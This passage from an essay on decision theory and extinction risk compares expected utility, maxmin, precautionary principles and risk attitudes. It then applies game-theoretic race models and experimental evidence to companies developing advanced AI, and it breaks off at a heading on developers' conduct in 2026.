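Pettigrew also argues that donors who don't mind risk should be cautious on behalf of others. He imagines a mountaineer leading a roped group towards a dangerous slope, with no time to consult them. Five of the eight would accept the risk of a serious fall and three would not. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, and concludes that people who decide for a group should give extra weight to its more risk-averse members. Most people are risk averse, so even a donor who isn't might have to support a painless end to humanity.

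In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) explain the mountaineer's duty more simply, by the principle that people should not expose others to serious harm without their consent. They also doubt that we can adopt the attitudes of people whose existence depends on our choice. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will grow up risk averse and have either a very happy or a very unhappy life. If they wait, they will have a different child, who will grow up to love risk and will certainly have a satisfactory life. The risk-averse child's attitude favours waiting and the risk-loving child's favours having a child now, so whichever child they have, that child's attitude implies that they should have chosen differently. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* likewise argues that no known way of combining people's attitudes both respects them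 and works when the population can vary.

In their best reply, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept the risk aversion but argue that a donor who fears a long miserable future can work directly against permanent totalitarianism or other likely causes of it. If two interventions reduce the probability of misery equally, one that makes good futures more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk. A supporter of Pettigrew's argument might answer that only extinction prevents such dangers from ever returning. But people are very unlikely to accept extinction voluntarily, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that violent attempts to bring it about could make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew leaves open whether we should accept his argument's conclusion or reject the ethical assumptions that lead to it.

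### When nobody knows the probability

For a new technology, the figure of 0.1% may be only one guess among many. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for such cases in 1989, known as maxmin expected utility. The decision-maker starts with a set of probability estimates, calculates the expected utility of each option under every estimate, and keeps only the lowest result for each option. They then choose the option whose lowest result is highest:

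V(x) = the minimum of E_q[u(x)] over all estimates q in the set

If estimates of the project's extinction risk range from 0.01% to 1%, the planner acts as if it were 1%, and the break-even ratio falls to 99. Like Stefánsson and Bradley's framework, the rule can explain why people prefer to bet on a coin they know to be fair over one whose bias they don't know, whichever side they bet on. That pattern violates expected utility's independence axiom, under which mixing two options with the same third option can't change which one is better. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep only a weaker version of this axiom.

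The decision then depends entirely on the most pessimistic estimate. If one more expert puts the risk at 20%, the break-even ratio falls to 4, however many others disagree. A planner can reasonably exclude estimates with too little evidence, but must then decide how much evidence is enough, which brings back the problem of choosing a threshold. Pessimism can also favour going ahead. If the world already faces an extinction risk of somewhere between 0 and 2%, and the project would replace it with a risk of at most 1%, a maxmin planner goes ahead for any gain.

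Precautionary principles also apply when the science is uncertain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* cites the 1992 Rio Declaration as an often-quoted version. It states that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which *The precaution controversy* quotes alongside it, calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment and doesn't mention cost. Under the Rio version, a planner couldn't postpone cost-effective safeguards just because the project's danger was unproven. But the Rio version doesn't address whether the project should go ahead.

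The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has a more definite version, which he calls the core precautionary principle. It tells people to choose the option with the best worst outcome, a rule known as maximin:

V(x) = the lowest value of u(x) in any possible state

The project's worst outcome is extinction and the worst outcome of refusing is the world as it is, so maximin forbids the project. Gardiner takes three conditions for using maximin from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic, so that the rule doesn't apply to wild speculation.

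These conditions make the principle much more plausible, but they also limit its use. It doesn't apply to the project if 0.1% is a well-supported estimate, or if the gain is something people care about a great deal, such as a cure for most diseases. The principle does give a clear reason to refuse a project that would only make rich people richer and whose dangers are realistic but impossible to measure.

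Cass Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precautionary principles is that they forbid every option. Suppose the project has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, but would also deflect an asteroid that has a 0.05% chance of causing it. A rule against taking any risk of extinction forbids both going ahead and refusing. Maximin gives no guidance either, because both options now have the same worst outcome. Lexical priority does, because it compares the two probabilities. The planner refuses, since refusing carries only the 0.05% risk.

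Sunstein still supports special precautions against irreversible or catastrophic harms, provided they are weighed against their costs, including any new dangers they create. He relies on option value for irreversible harms, and he compares the extra cost of guarding against catastrophes to an insurance premium. This avoids the contradiction, but regulators must still judge how large the premium should be, and choosing a utility for extinction under expected utility already requires much the same judgment.

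Another objection is that precautionary rules can be inconsistent. Martin Peterson and Stefánsson have argued that if a precautionary rule allows better results otherwise to outweigh even some increase in the likelihood of catastrophe, it must either rank options in a circle or give conflicting advice about choices taken separately and together. For example, a regulator might approve each chemical in a group but have to ban the group, even if the chemicals don't interact. The argument doesn't apply to lexical priority, which never allows this trade-off, but under lexical priority the smallest difference in the risk of catastrophe decides the choice.

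### Risking other people's lives

The rules so far take no account of who bears the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström 2025) begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car. The passengers refuse, and Häggström argues that AI companies should be even more reluctant to take such risks. Writing in August 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, he acknowledges that a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes. But billions of lives are at stake, nobody knows the probability of disaster, and AI companies, unlike the taxi driver, don't ask permission from the people they put at risk.

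Expected utility alone explains why the passengers refuse, since they would accept only if they valued five minutes at more than a hundredth of their lives. Häggström does not offer a special decision rule for AI either. He regards a probability of 10⁻³⁰ as too small to matter. He calculates that a one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, which he thinks deserve very serious weight but may not settle the question. By the same calculation, the project with a 0.1% risk means eight million expected deaths.

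The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who doesn't give a figure for himself, warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At 0.1%, it would take 693.

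Consent is harder to turn into a rule. If every person could veto a risk to their own life, nobody could build a new airport or power station. If a majority could decide, some people would bear risks they had rejected. Häggström therefore thinks that informed consent in the medical sense doesn't suit projects that affect everyone. He argues for collective consent through elections in which well-informed voters debate the risks of AI. This requirement concerns who may decide, and it would apply even if a developer had estimated the risk correctly and the expected gain was positive.

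### Aversion to making no difference

A cautious person may also avoid work against unlikely catastrophes. If a donor pays to remove a 0.1% risk of extinction, there is a 99.9% chance that the money makes no difference, because humanity would have survived anyway. Someone who dislikes that prospect may prefer a charity that is sure to help a few people. Philosophers call this difference-making risk aversion. It concerns what one's own action achieves, whereas ordinary risk aversion concerns how things turn out.

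With the weight p², the two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a donor values each of eight billion lives equally. If they apply the weight to what happens to the world, removing the 0.1% risk of extinction is worth about 16 million lives, twice its expected value, so they are more eager to prevent extinction than a risk-neutral person would be. If they apply the same weight to the difference they make, removing the risk is worth 0.001² × 8 billion, or 8,000 lives, so they are far less eager than a risk-neutral person.

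The understandable wish to make a difference can lead a group to a terrible result. Suppose 1,000 donors can each either save 10,000 people for certain or remove a separate 0.1% risk of extinction. If each donor weights the difference they make by the square of its probability, they all choose to save the 10,000. Together they save ten million people but leave in place a 63% chance of extinction that they could have eliminated.

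### The rules applied to the same project

The verdicts below assume that refusing the project carries no risk of extinction. The ratio is the badness of extinction divided by the goodness of the gain, at the point where the planner starts to refuse.

| Rule | Verdict on the project | Axiom given up | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Accept if the ratio is below 999 | None | A large enough gain justifies the risk |
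| Lexical priority | Refuse, whatever the gain | Continuity | The smallest difference in risk decides |
| Lexical priority above a threshold of 0.15% | Accept if the ratio is below 999 | Continuity | Two acceptable projects can be unacceptable together |
| Chichilnisky's criterion, λ = 0.99 | Accept if the ratio is below 90, or below 1,009 if extinction lies outside the tail | That a sufficiently improbable event cannot reverse a ranking | The weight is subjective and hardly depends on the size of the risk |
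| Risk-weighted expected utility, weight p² | Accept if the ratio is below 499 | Independence | Extinction gets no more extra weight than any other equally likely worst case |
| Maxmin expected utility, estimates from 0.01% to 1% | Accept if the ratio is below 99 | Independence | The most pessimistic estimate decides |
| Gardiner's core precautionary principle | Refuse if its conditions hold, otherwise no verdict | Continuity, where it applies | No guidance if every option could end in extinction |

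## What a developer's own payoffs register

The decision rules so far are for a planner who counts the harm to everyone. A developer is a company, and most of the harm in a catastrophe would fall on people outside it. Risk aversion can't make a company cautious about losses it doesn't bear, however sharply its utility function curves.

### Limited liability

The owners of a limited company can lose the money they put into it, but nobody can make them pay its remaining debts. Lawyers describe someone who can't pay the damages they owe as judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear power plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company treats it as costing $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the risk, and then spend too little on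 making it safe.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets faces a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is $1 billion.

This gap affects how much the company spends on safety. Suppose spending x billion dollars lowers the risk from 1% to 1%/(1 + x). If we count all the harm, the expected cost in billions is x + 100/(1 + x), which is lowest at x = 9, where the risk falls to 0.1%. The company's own expected cost is about x + 1/(1 + x), which is lowest at x = 0, so it spends almost nothing. Even with $400 billion in assets, it would spend only about $1 billion.

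These figures assume strict liability, under which the company owes damages whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, which gives it a stronger reason to be careful. Shavell shows that this rule can lead a company to take full care even if it couldn't pay for all the harm. In the example, the company takes full care once it has about $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the possible harm. A company with $100 billion would ignore the rule, because it would have to spend $9 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion.

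Even a risk-averse company may sensibly refuse to buy liability insurance, which would leave an insurer with more money to worry about the danger, if the liability could exceed what the company owns. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends 70% of the premium on harm they could never have paid for. For the developer, the fair premium for full cover would be $100 billion, which is everything it owns.

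Governments can require companies to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) finds that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk if insurers can observe how careful a company is, and that both requirements may keep out some companies that ought to operate. Neither requirement would be practical for a harm of $10 trillion. Extinction would involve two failures that Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*: the injurer can't pay, and nobody takes the injurer to court.

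A company's profits are therefore the same whether an accident does $100 billion of harm or kills everyone. Risk aversion over profit doesn't change this. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has an even chance of gaining $150 billion or doing $200 billion of harm. Counting all the harm, the gamble loses $25 billion on average, but the company ends with either $250 billion or nothing. A risk-neutral owner takes the gamble, because the company would be worth $125 billion on average, more than it is now. An owner with square-root utility (γ = 0.5) refuses, but would refuse just as firmly if the harm were only $100 billion, when the gamble gains $25 billion on average. This owner is afraid of bankruptcy, and any harm beyond what would bankrupt the company doesn't affect their decision.

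### Shareholders and founders

People who own the same company can want it to take very different risks, even if they have the same γ. Suppose a company's shares are equally likely to double in value or fall to zero. If both have a γ of 2, an investor with 1% of their wealth in the company would give up 1% of their stake to avoid this gamble, while a founder with 90% of their wealth in it would give up 90% of theirs. The investor owns shares in many other companies, so good and bad luck mostly cancel across them, and the investor wants managers to ignore risks that affect only this company.

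A catastrophe would affect other companies too. If half of the $10 trillion of harm fell on other listed companies, an investor who owned the same fraction of every company would lose 50 times as much on the others as on the developer. Such an investor has a financial reason to want more safety than the developer's own accounts would justify. But this reason covers only damage to the investor's other holdings, and it doesn't apply to someone who wants to get rich from one company's shares.

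Limited liability can't protect founders from dying in an extinction. The growth models imply that very rich founders would be extremely cautious if they cared only about their own consumption. With Jones's utility function at γ = 2, someone who consumes 100 times the American average has a utility of 6.99 out of a maximum of 7, and would accept at most about a 0.14% risk of death for unlimited wealth. But with logarithmic utility, the same person would accept about an 18% risk of death for ten times their present consumption.

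If a founder knowingly runs a risk larger than 0.14%, we can't tell from that choice whether they have a low γ or want something that money doesn't buy, such as fame, a cure for a disease or influence over how AI develops.

The founder's own death also counts as only one life in this calculation. A founder who values their life at $100 billion would pay about $1 billion to remove a 1% risk of dying, and adding that to the company's expected loss only doubles it. If we value each of eight billion lives at only $1 million, a 1% risk of everyone dying is an expected loss of $80 trillion.

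### When a rival will take the same risk

A developer may also believe that holding back won't make anyone safer. Suppose a rival will deploy a dangerous system whatever the developer does, with the same probability p of killing everyone. If death has a utility of zero, the developer compares

(1 − p) · u(win) with (1 − p) · u(lose)

The factor 1 − p appears on both sides, so p has no effect on the choice. The developer races if it prefers winning to losing, even when it thinks extinction is almost certain. This is true at every γ and however much the developer values being alive.

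If holding back lowers the risk from p₁ to p₂, the risk matters again. As long as losing is better than death, holding back is the better choice when

(1 − p₂) / (1 − p₁) > u(win) / u(lose)

The left side is the factor by which holding back raises the chance of survival. The right side is how many times better it is to survive as the winner than as the loser.

Suppose γ is 2, the winner consumes ten times as much as the loser, racing carries a 20% risk, and holding back removes it. The left side is then 1/0.8, or 1.25. For the right side, we can add a constant to utility for being alive and measure v, the value of a year of life, at the loser's consumption. Losing then has a utility of v, and winning v + 0.9.

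| v | u(win) / u(lose) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.15 | Hold back |
| 2 | 1.45 | Race |

The two developers would make the same choices between money gambles, but one races and the other doesn't. The decision whether to race switches at v = 3.6.

The inequality also shows that a small reduction in risk matters more when the danger is great, so even a very slight influence on the outcome can be enough to stop a developer who expects disaster. If holding back lowers the risk from 2% to 1%, the chance of survival rises by only about 1%, and the developer with v = 6 chooses to race. If holding back lowers the risk from 99% to 98%, the chance of survival doubles, and the same developer holds back.

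### Enmity between teams

Economists' and philosophers' models of the race to develop AI attach payoffs to different things. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, assign utilities directly to three outcomes. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. They call e enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

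Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

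s = μ / (e·n)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous here because each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to be what causes the disaster.

Knowing more about the race can also raise the risk. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%. The stronger team always wins, but it has to cut safety to stay ahead when the other is close behind.

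Risk aversion is not a separate parameter in this model, because e already reflects it. In the race inequality, e is 1 − u(lose)/u(win), the largest extra risk of extinction that a developer would accept rather than let a perfectly safe rival win. For the two developers above, e is 13% if v is 6 and 31% if v is 2. A developer can therefore have a high e because it values being alive less, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

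### Why Tan and the RAND researchers disagree

Tan applies the argument about p to a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work. Both players are risk neutral. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

leader: (1 − p)·V − p·D − I

follower: −p·D

Here V is the value of AGI, D is the cost of a catastrophe to each player, and I is the leader's investment. The expected cost of a catastrophe, p·D, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels when the player compares the two. The player deploys if V is more than I/(1 − p), whatever the size of D.

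Suppose I is $1 trillion, D is $100 trillion and p is 20%. A player will deploy first if AGI is worth more than $1.25 trillion, but the leader breaks even only if it is worth $26.25 trillion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose. A planner who counted the loss to both players would wait until AGI was worth $51.25 trillion. If D doubles, the deployment threshold stays the same and the leader's break-even value rises to $51.25 trillion, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring anyone.

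Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, reach a more hopeful result. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which represents catastrophic risk. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. Payoffs are linear, so risk aversion plays no part. When both countries are holding back, neither gains by accelerating if

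c > (0.5 − x)·(A − B)

The right side is the extra value a country can expect from accelerating alone. Suppose A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.1, which makes the right side 40. If c is 30, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and get 20 each, although they would get 50 each if both held back. If c is 60, a country that accelerates alone gets 30 instead of 50, so mutual restraint is stable.

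But mutual acceleration is also a stable outcome. If one country accelerates, the other gets −50 by holding back and −10 by accelerating too. Both figures include the loss of 60, so it cancels out of the comparison, as it does in Tan's model. Abraham and colleagues therefore emphasise ways for each country to verify what the other is doing.

The two models give different results because their assumptions about the rival differ. According to Tan, the RAND researchers study the choice before a race begins, while he studies deployment in a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. In the RAND model, a country that breaks a mutual restraint creates the danger itself, so the danger deters it, whereas in Tan's model the danger exists whatever the player does.

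The developer with a v of 6 shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose that if neither side deploys, everyone keeps the loser's consumption, and that deployment by either side carries a 20% risk. With the same attitude to risk, this developer holds back if it thinks the rival is less than 40% likely to deploy and races if it thinks the chance is higher.

Tan is right that a shared danger may fail to deter a race, but he overstates the result when he claims that the size of the catastrophe, D, has no bearing on the decision. D cancels out only because he compares leading and following at the same moment of deployment. In his own model, safety improves the longer the players wait, so if holding back might delay both players, it would lower the risk and D would matter.

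Fear of catastrophe can speed up a race. If a player thinks its own system would be safer than its rival's, it expects going first to lower the risk, and Tan calls the resulting gain the "saviour premium". Suppose a player puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30%. With D at $100 trillion, going first is worth an extra $10 trillion, so the player would deploy even if AGI were worthless. Both players can believe they are the safer one, and then the player that fears catastrophe most has the strongest reason to hurry.

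Tan also considers making developers deposit money before they deploy, since nobody could collect damages after extinction. He calculates a required deposit of 2D, or $200 trillion in the example, and concedes that no one could pay it. In his equation, the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves dangerous, but in his description, the developer loses it for any deployment without a safety certificate. If forfeiture is certain, the required deposit is 2pD, or $40 trillion, which is still far more than any company could pay.

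### The most reckless rival

Before the first atomic test, some physicists feared that it might ignite the atmosphere. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the American project, first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. Compton later decided to go ahead if the chance of ignition was below about three in a million, though Polborn doubts that anyone could have calculated it so exactly.

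In his model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but restrictions looser than some unknown level cause a catastrophe. Only the loosest player's choice determines whether a catastrophe happens. A catastrophe is worth −1, surviving without winning is worth 0, and winning is worth a positive number w, which can differ between players.

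In every equilibrium in which players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restraint. If one player is less restrained than the rest, the others can improve their chances of winning by relaxing to the same level, without adding to the danger that player has already created. Whether the players can sustain a given level of restraint depends only on the player with the highest w, who has the most to gain by choosing less.

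As with enmity, w already includes any risk aversion. For the developers in the race inequality, w is 0.15 if v is 6 and 0.45 if v is 2. If these two developers compete, the first will match the level set by the second, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the first was just as willing to risk extinction. If a small technical lead is almost certain to decide the contest, both will drop all restrictions, however little they value winning.

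In this model, the danger can be greatest when there are only two players. With w at 0.15, the incentive to loosen restrictions, relative to the danger, falls by about a third when the number of players rises from two to five. This is because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more players, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each of them. Armstrong and colleagues usually get the opposite result because in their model a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins.

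Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make the race riskier. Firms in their model divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of it goes to speed.

They identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI. UChicago Harris (2026) quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. For the same reason, the risk cancels out of a firm's decision when a rival is sure to go ahead.

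Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but the critical size also determines whether they raise or lower the risk that AGI proves disastrous when it arrives. With few competitors, giving each firm more resources may make the outcome safer because firms can then pursue both speed and safety. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may therefore support industry-wide rules out of self-interest.

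| Model | What a player gains or loses | Where risk aversion enters | What drives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 1 for winning, 1 − e if a rival wins, 0 for disaster | Only through e | Enmity, and how much speed a team gains by cutting safety |
| Tan | The value of AGI, less investment and a shared catastrophe | Nowhere, since players are risk neutral | The rival will deploy anyway |
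| Abraham and colleagues | A for first place, B for second, less c if anyone accelerates | Nowhere, since payoffs are linear | Whether c exceeds the gain from accelerating alone |
| Polborn | w for winning, 0 for losing, −1 for catastrophe | Only through w | The player with the highest w, and how decisive a lead is |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The expected value of AGI, including the risk of doom | No separate measure, since firms compare expected payoffs | The number of firms and their resources |

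### Fear of losing the race

Unlike these models, the race inequality has a γ that we can raise to see what a more risk-averse developer would do. The result depends on whether the developer is hoping for a gain or trying to avoid a loss.

Suppose today's consumption is 1, v is 6, and the winner of a race consumes four times as much as the loser. This can happen because the winner rises to 4 while the loser stays at 1, or because the loser falls to 0.25 while the winner stays at 1. The figures below are the largest extinction risk the developer would accept in each case rather than let a perfectly safe rival win.

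| γ | Racing for a gain | Racing to avoid a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 11% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | Any risk |

A higher γ makes the developer more cautious in the first race, because extra consumption adds less utility, but more reckless in the second, because a fall in consumption takes away much more utility. At γ = 3, consuming a quarter of today's level is worse than being dead, so the developer would accept any risk of extinction to avoid it. Jones's function may fit badly at such low consumption, but the pattern is already clear at γ = 1 and 2.

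The second race poorly describes a founder who would still be very rich after losing, though it better fits a government that expects a rival's AGI to leave it powerless. At γ = 2, a founder whose consumption would fall from 100 times the average to ten times would accept only about a 1.3% risk of extinction to prevent that loss. If such a founder accepts a much higher risk, fear of losing money is unlikely to be the reason.

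Sharing the prize would insure developers against losing. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model. If the winner gives away half of the prize, and each team considers those donations 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.56. With two teams that know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 45%.

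In the race to avoid a loss, a risk-averse developer has a strong reason to accept such a deal. Suppose the winner gives the loser a quarter of today's consumption, leaving the winner with 0.75 and the loser with 0.5. At γ = 2, the extinction risk the developer would accept to win falls from 50% to 12%. If each side has an even chance of winning, its expected utility also rises from 4.5 to 5.3, before counting the lower risk of extinction. Bova and colleagues likewise find that firms gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. But they acknowledge that a winner might break the promise, and might by then be powerful enough to disrupt enforcement in court.

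## What experiments and developers' conduct show

In the race models, a developer's choice depends on what it would gain by winning and what its rivals are likely to do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested whether a person's attitude to gambles over money also affects the choice. They recruited people online, measured their attitudes to such gambles, and paired them to play as two companies racing to develop a technology.

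### A race for two pounds

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward one step, and an Unsafe move one and a half. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of their moves that were Unsafe, reaching 10%, 60% or 90% if every move was Unsafe.

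These rules reward a little risk-taking even when the maximum chance of a setback is 90%. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each gets 59 units. A player who switches to Unsafe once wins the race and can expect about 99 units, after allowing for a 10% chance of a setback. But if both choose Unsafe in every round, each can expect only 6.8 units.

Fernández Domingos and Han measured attitudes to risk with the Eckel-Grossman task, in which people pick one of six gambles with even odds. The safest always pays 28 units, and the riskiest pays 2 or 70. The most common choice paid 20 or 44. If we count only these payments, someone with CRRA utility who makes that choice has a γ between about 0.7 and 1.2. If we also count £10,000 of savings, γ would have to be more than 11,000, an absurd value of the kind Rabin's theorem predicts. The task therefore measures how people feel about small bets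 in isolation. If that attitude carries over to other decisions, it should carry over to a race for £2, where the stakes are also small.

The main regressions cover 338 participants and 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. The data supported neither of the two main predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. They expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. They also expected people who had picked riskier gambles to choose Unsafe more often. These people were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so, but the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The margin of error also makes a large effect in the expected direction unlikely. If people who picked the safest gamble chose Unsafe 58% of the time, those who picked the riskiest would have done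 so at most about 63% of the time.

After seeing the first results, Fernández Domingos and Han added the races with a maximum risk of 10%. Players in these races chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than in the others (one caption in the paper reverses this comparison). But these races took place later, and 69% of the players were South African, compared with 23% in the races with a maximum risk of 60%. The difference was no longer significant in the main regressions, which control for nationality.

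Rivals' behaviour was a better predictor. In Fernández Domingos and Han's unplanned analyses, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. The coefficient was about 0.6, enough to raise a 50% chance of an Unsafe move to about 65%. In their preregistered model, which allows for some pairs playing more riskily than others throughout, the coefficient was only 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs rather than responses to a rival's last move.

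The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When players had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

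Fernández Domingos and Han can reproduce the broad pattern with a model in which players have no attitude to risk. A strategy spreads if it earns more on average than the others. When the maximum risk is 10%, the most successful strategy is to choose Unsafe every time. At 60%, it is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90%, it is to start with Safe and then copy the rival. The version of the model that best fits the data includes a lot of random behaviour, so it only roughly describes what people did.

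Players in the experiment risked only their own winnings, and a player who lost the race was in no danger, whereas the loser of a race to build dangerous AI may die because of the winner's recklessness. The experiment therefore did not test caution about a shared catastrophe. Still, if attitudes to money gambles predict caution elsewhere, the link should have been easy to find here, because the gambles and the race used the same currency and similar stakes and took place in the same session. Players' choices of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race, although one choice among six gambles is a crude measure of attitude to risk.

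### Whether caution carries over from one choice to another

Economic models usually give each person a single utility function for wealth, which should apply to every choice about money. Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, examined this with data on just under 13,000 American employees of Alcoa, an aluminium company. In 2004 these employees chose separately how much health, drug, dental, short-term disability and long-term disability insurance to buy. They also chose how to invest their retirement savings.

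An employee's other insurance choices predicted any one insurance choice about four times as well as detailed demographic facts did. Their investments predicted it much less well, though the prediction was better for employees who were older, earned more or seemed to know more about finance. A single level of risk aversion could explain all six choices for just over 30% of employees. Einav and colleagues reached even this figure with a lenient test, which compared employees with one another and let the general level of caution differ between the six areas.

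People have some general tendency to be cautious or bold with money, but it predicts their choices less well when those choices are less alike. Barseghyan, Prince and Teitelbaum (2011), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?*, found that many households were more risk averse when insuring their homes than when insuring their cars. Barseghyan, Teitelbaum and Xu (2018) compared five kinds of property and liability insurance. The households most willing to bear risk in one choice were also the most willing in others with stakes of a similar size, but not in choices with stakes of a very different size. Differences in wealth and access to credit did not seem to explain this. The difference in stakes between an insurance policy and human extinction is much larger than any in their data.

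In 2002, the psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz asked American students how likely they were to take risks with money, health, recreation, ethics and their social lives. The students were not consistently cautious or bold across these areas. The differences were related mostly to how dangerous and rewarding they thought each activity was, not to how they felt about the danger they perceived. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found more support for a general risk-taking trait in a large survey published in 2011. According to Einav and colleagues' summary, the trait explained only a little of people's behaviour but did well compared with other predictors.

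Measures of risk-taking differ most between what people say about themselves and what they do in experiments. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin on 39 such measures. Some asked people to rate their own willingness to take risks, some asked about habits such as smoking and gambling, and others set tasks that mostly involved real money. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, made similar comparisons with data on 460,333 people and found an average correlation of only 0.17 between measures.

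| Measures compared | Average correlation in Frey and colleagues | Average correlation in Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-ratings with other self-ratings | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Habits with other habits | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Tasks with other tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Tasks with self-ratings | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
| Tasks with habits | 0.03 | About 0.1 or less |

Frey and colleagues found a general willingness to take risks that showed in people's self-ratings and habits. According to the University of Basel, it accounts for 61% of the variance that their statistical model explains. It was stable among the 109 people who took the tests again six months later. But tasks with money gambles revealed little about it. If a developer's chief executive has a general attitude to risk, we would probably learn more about it from a questionnaire than by offering them bets.

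Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the tasks. Bagaïni and colleagues put the tasks' reliability at 0.25, meaning that about three quarters of the variation in people's results is random error, compared with a reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings. The tasks' low reliability may be one reason the gambles predicted so little in the race experiment. But noise can't explain all of the disagreement between tasks and self-ratings. With the standard correction for random error, a correlation of 0.1 between them would rise only to about 0.26.

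The measures that Bagaïni and colleagues collected cover 14 areas of life, including driving, drugs, investment and sex, but not risks to humanity. So we have no direct estimate of how well someone's attitude to money gambles predicts their caution about extinction. The evidence from more ordinary risks gives little reason to expect a strong connection.

### What developers did in 2026

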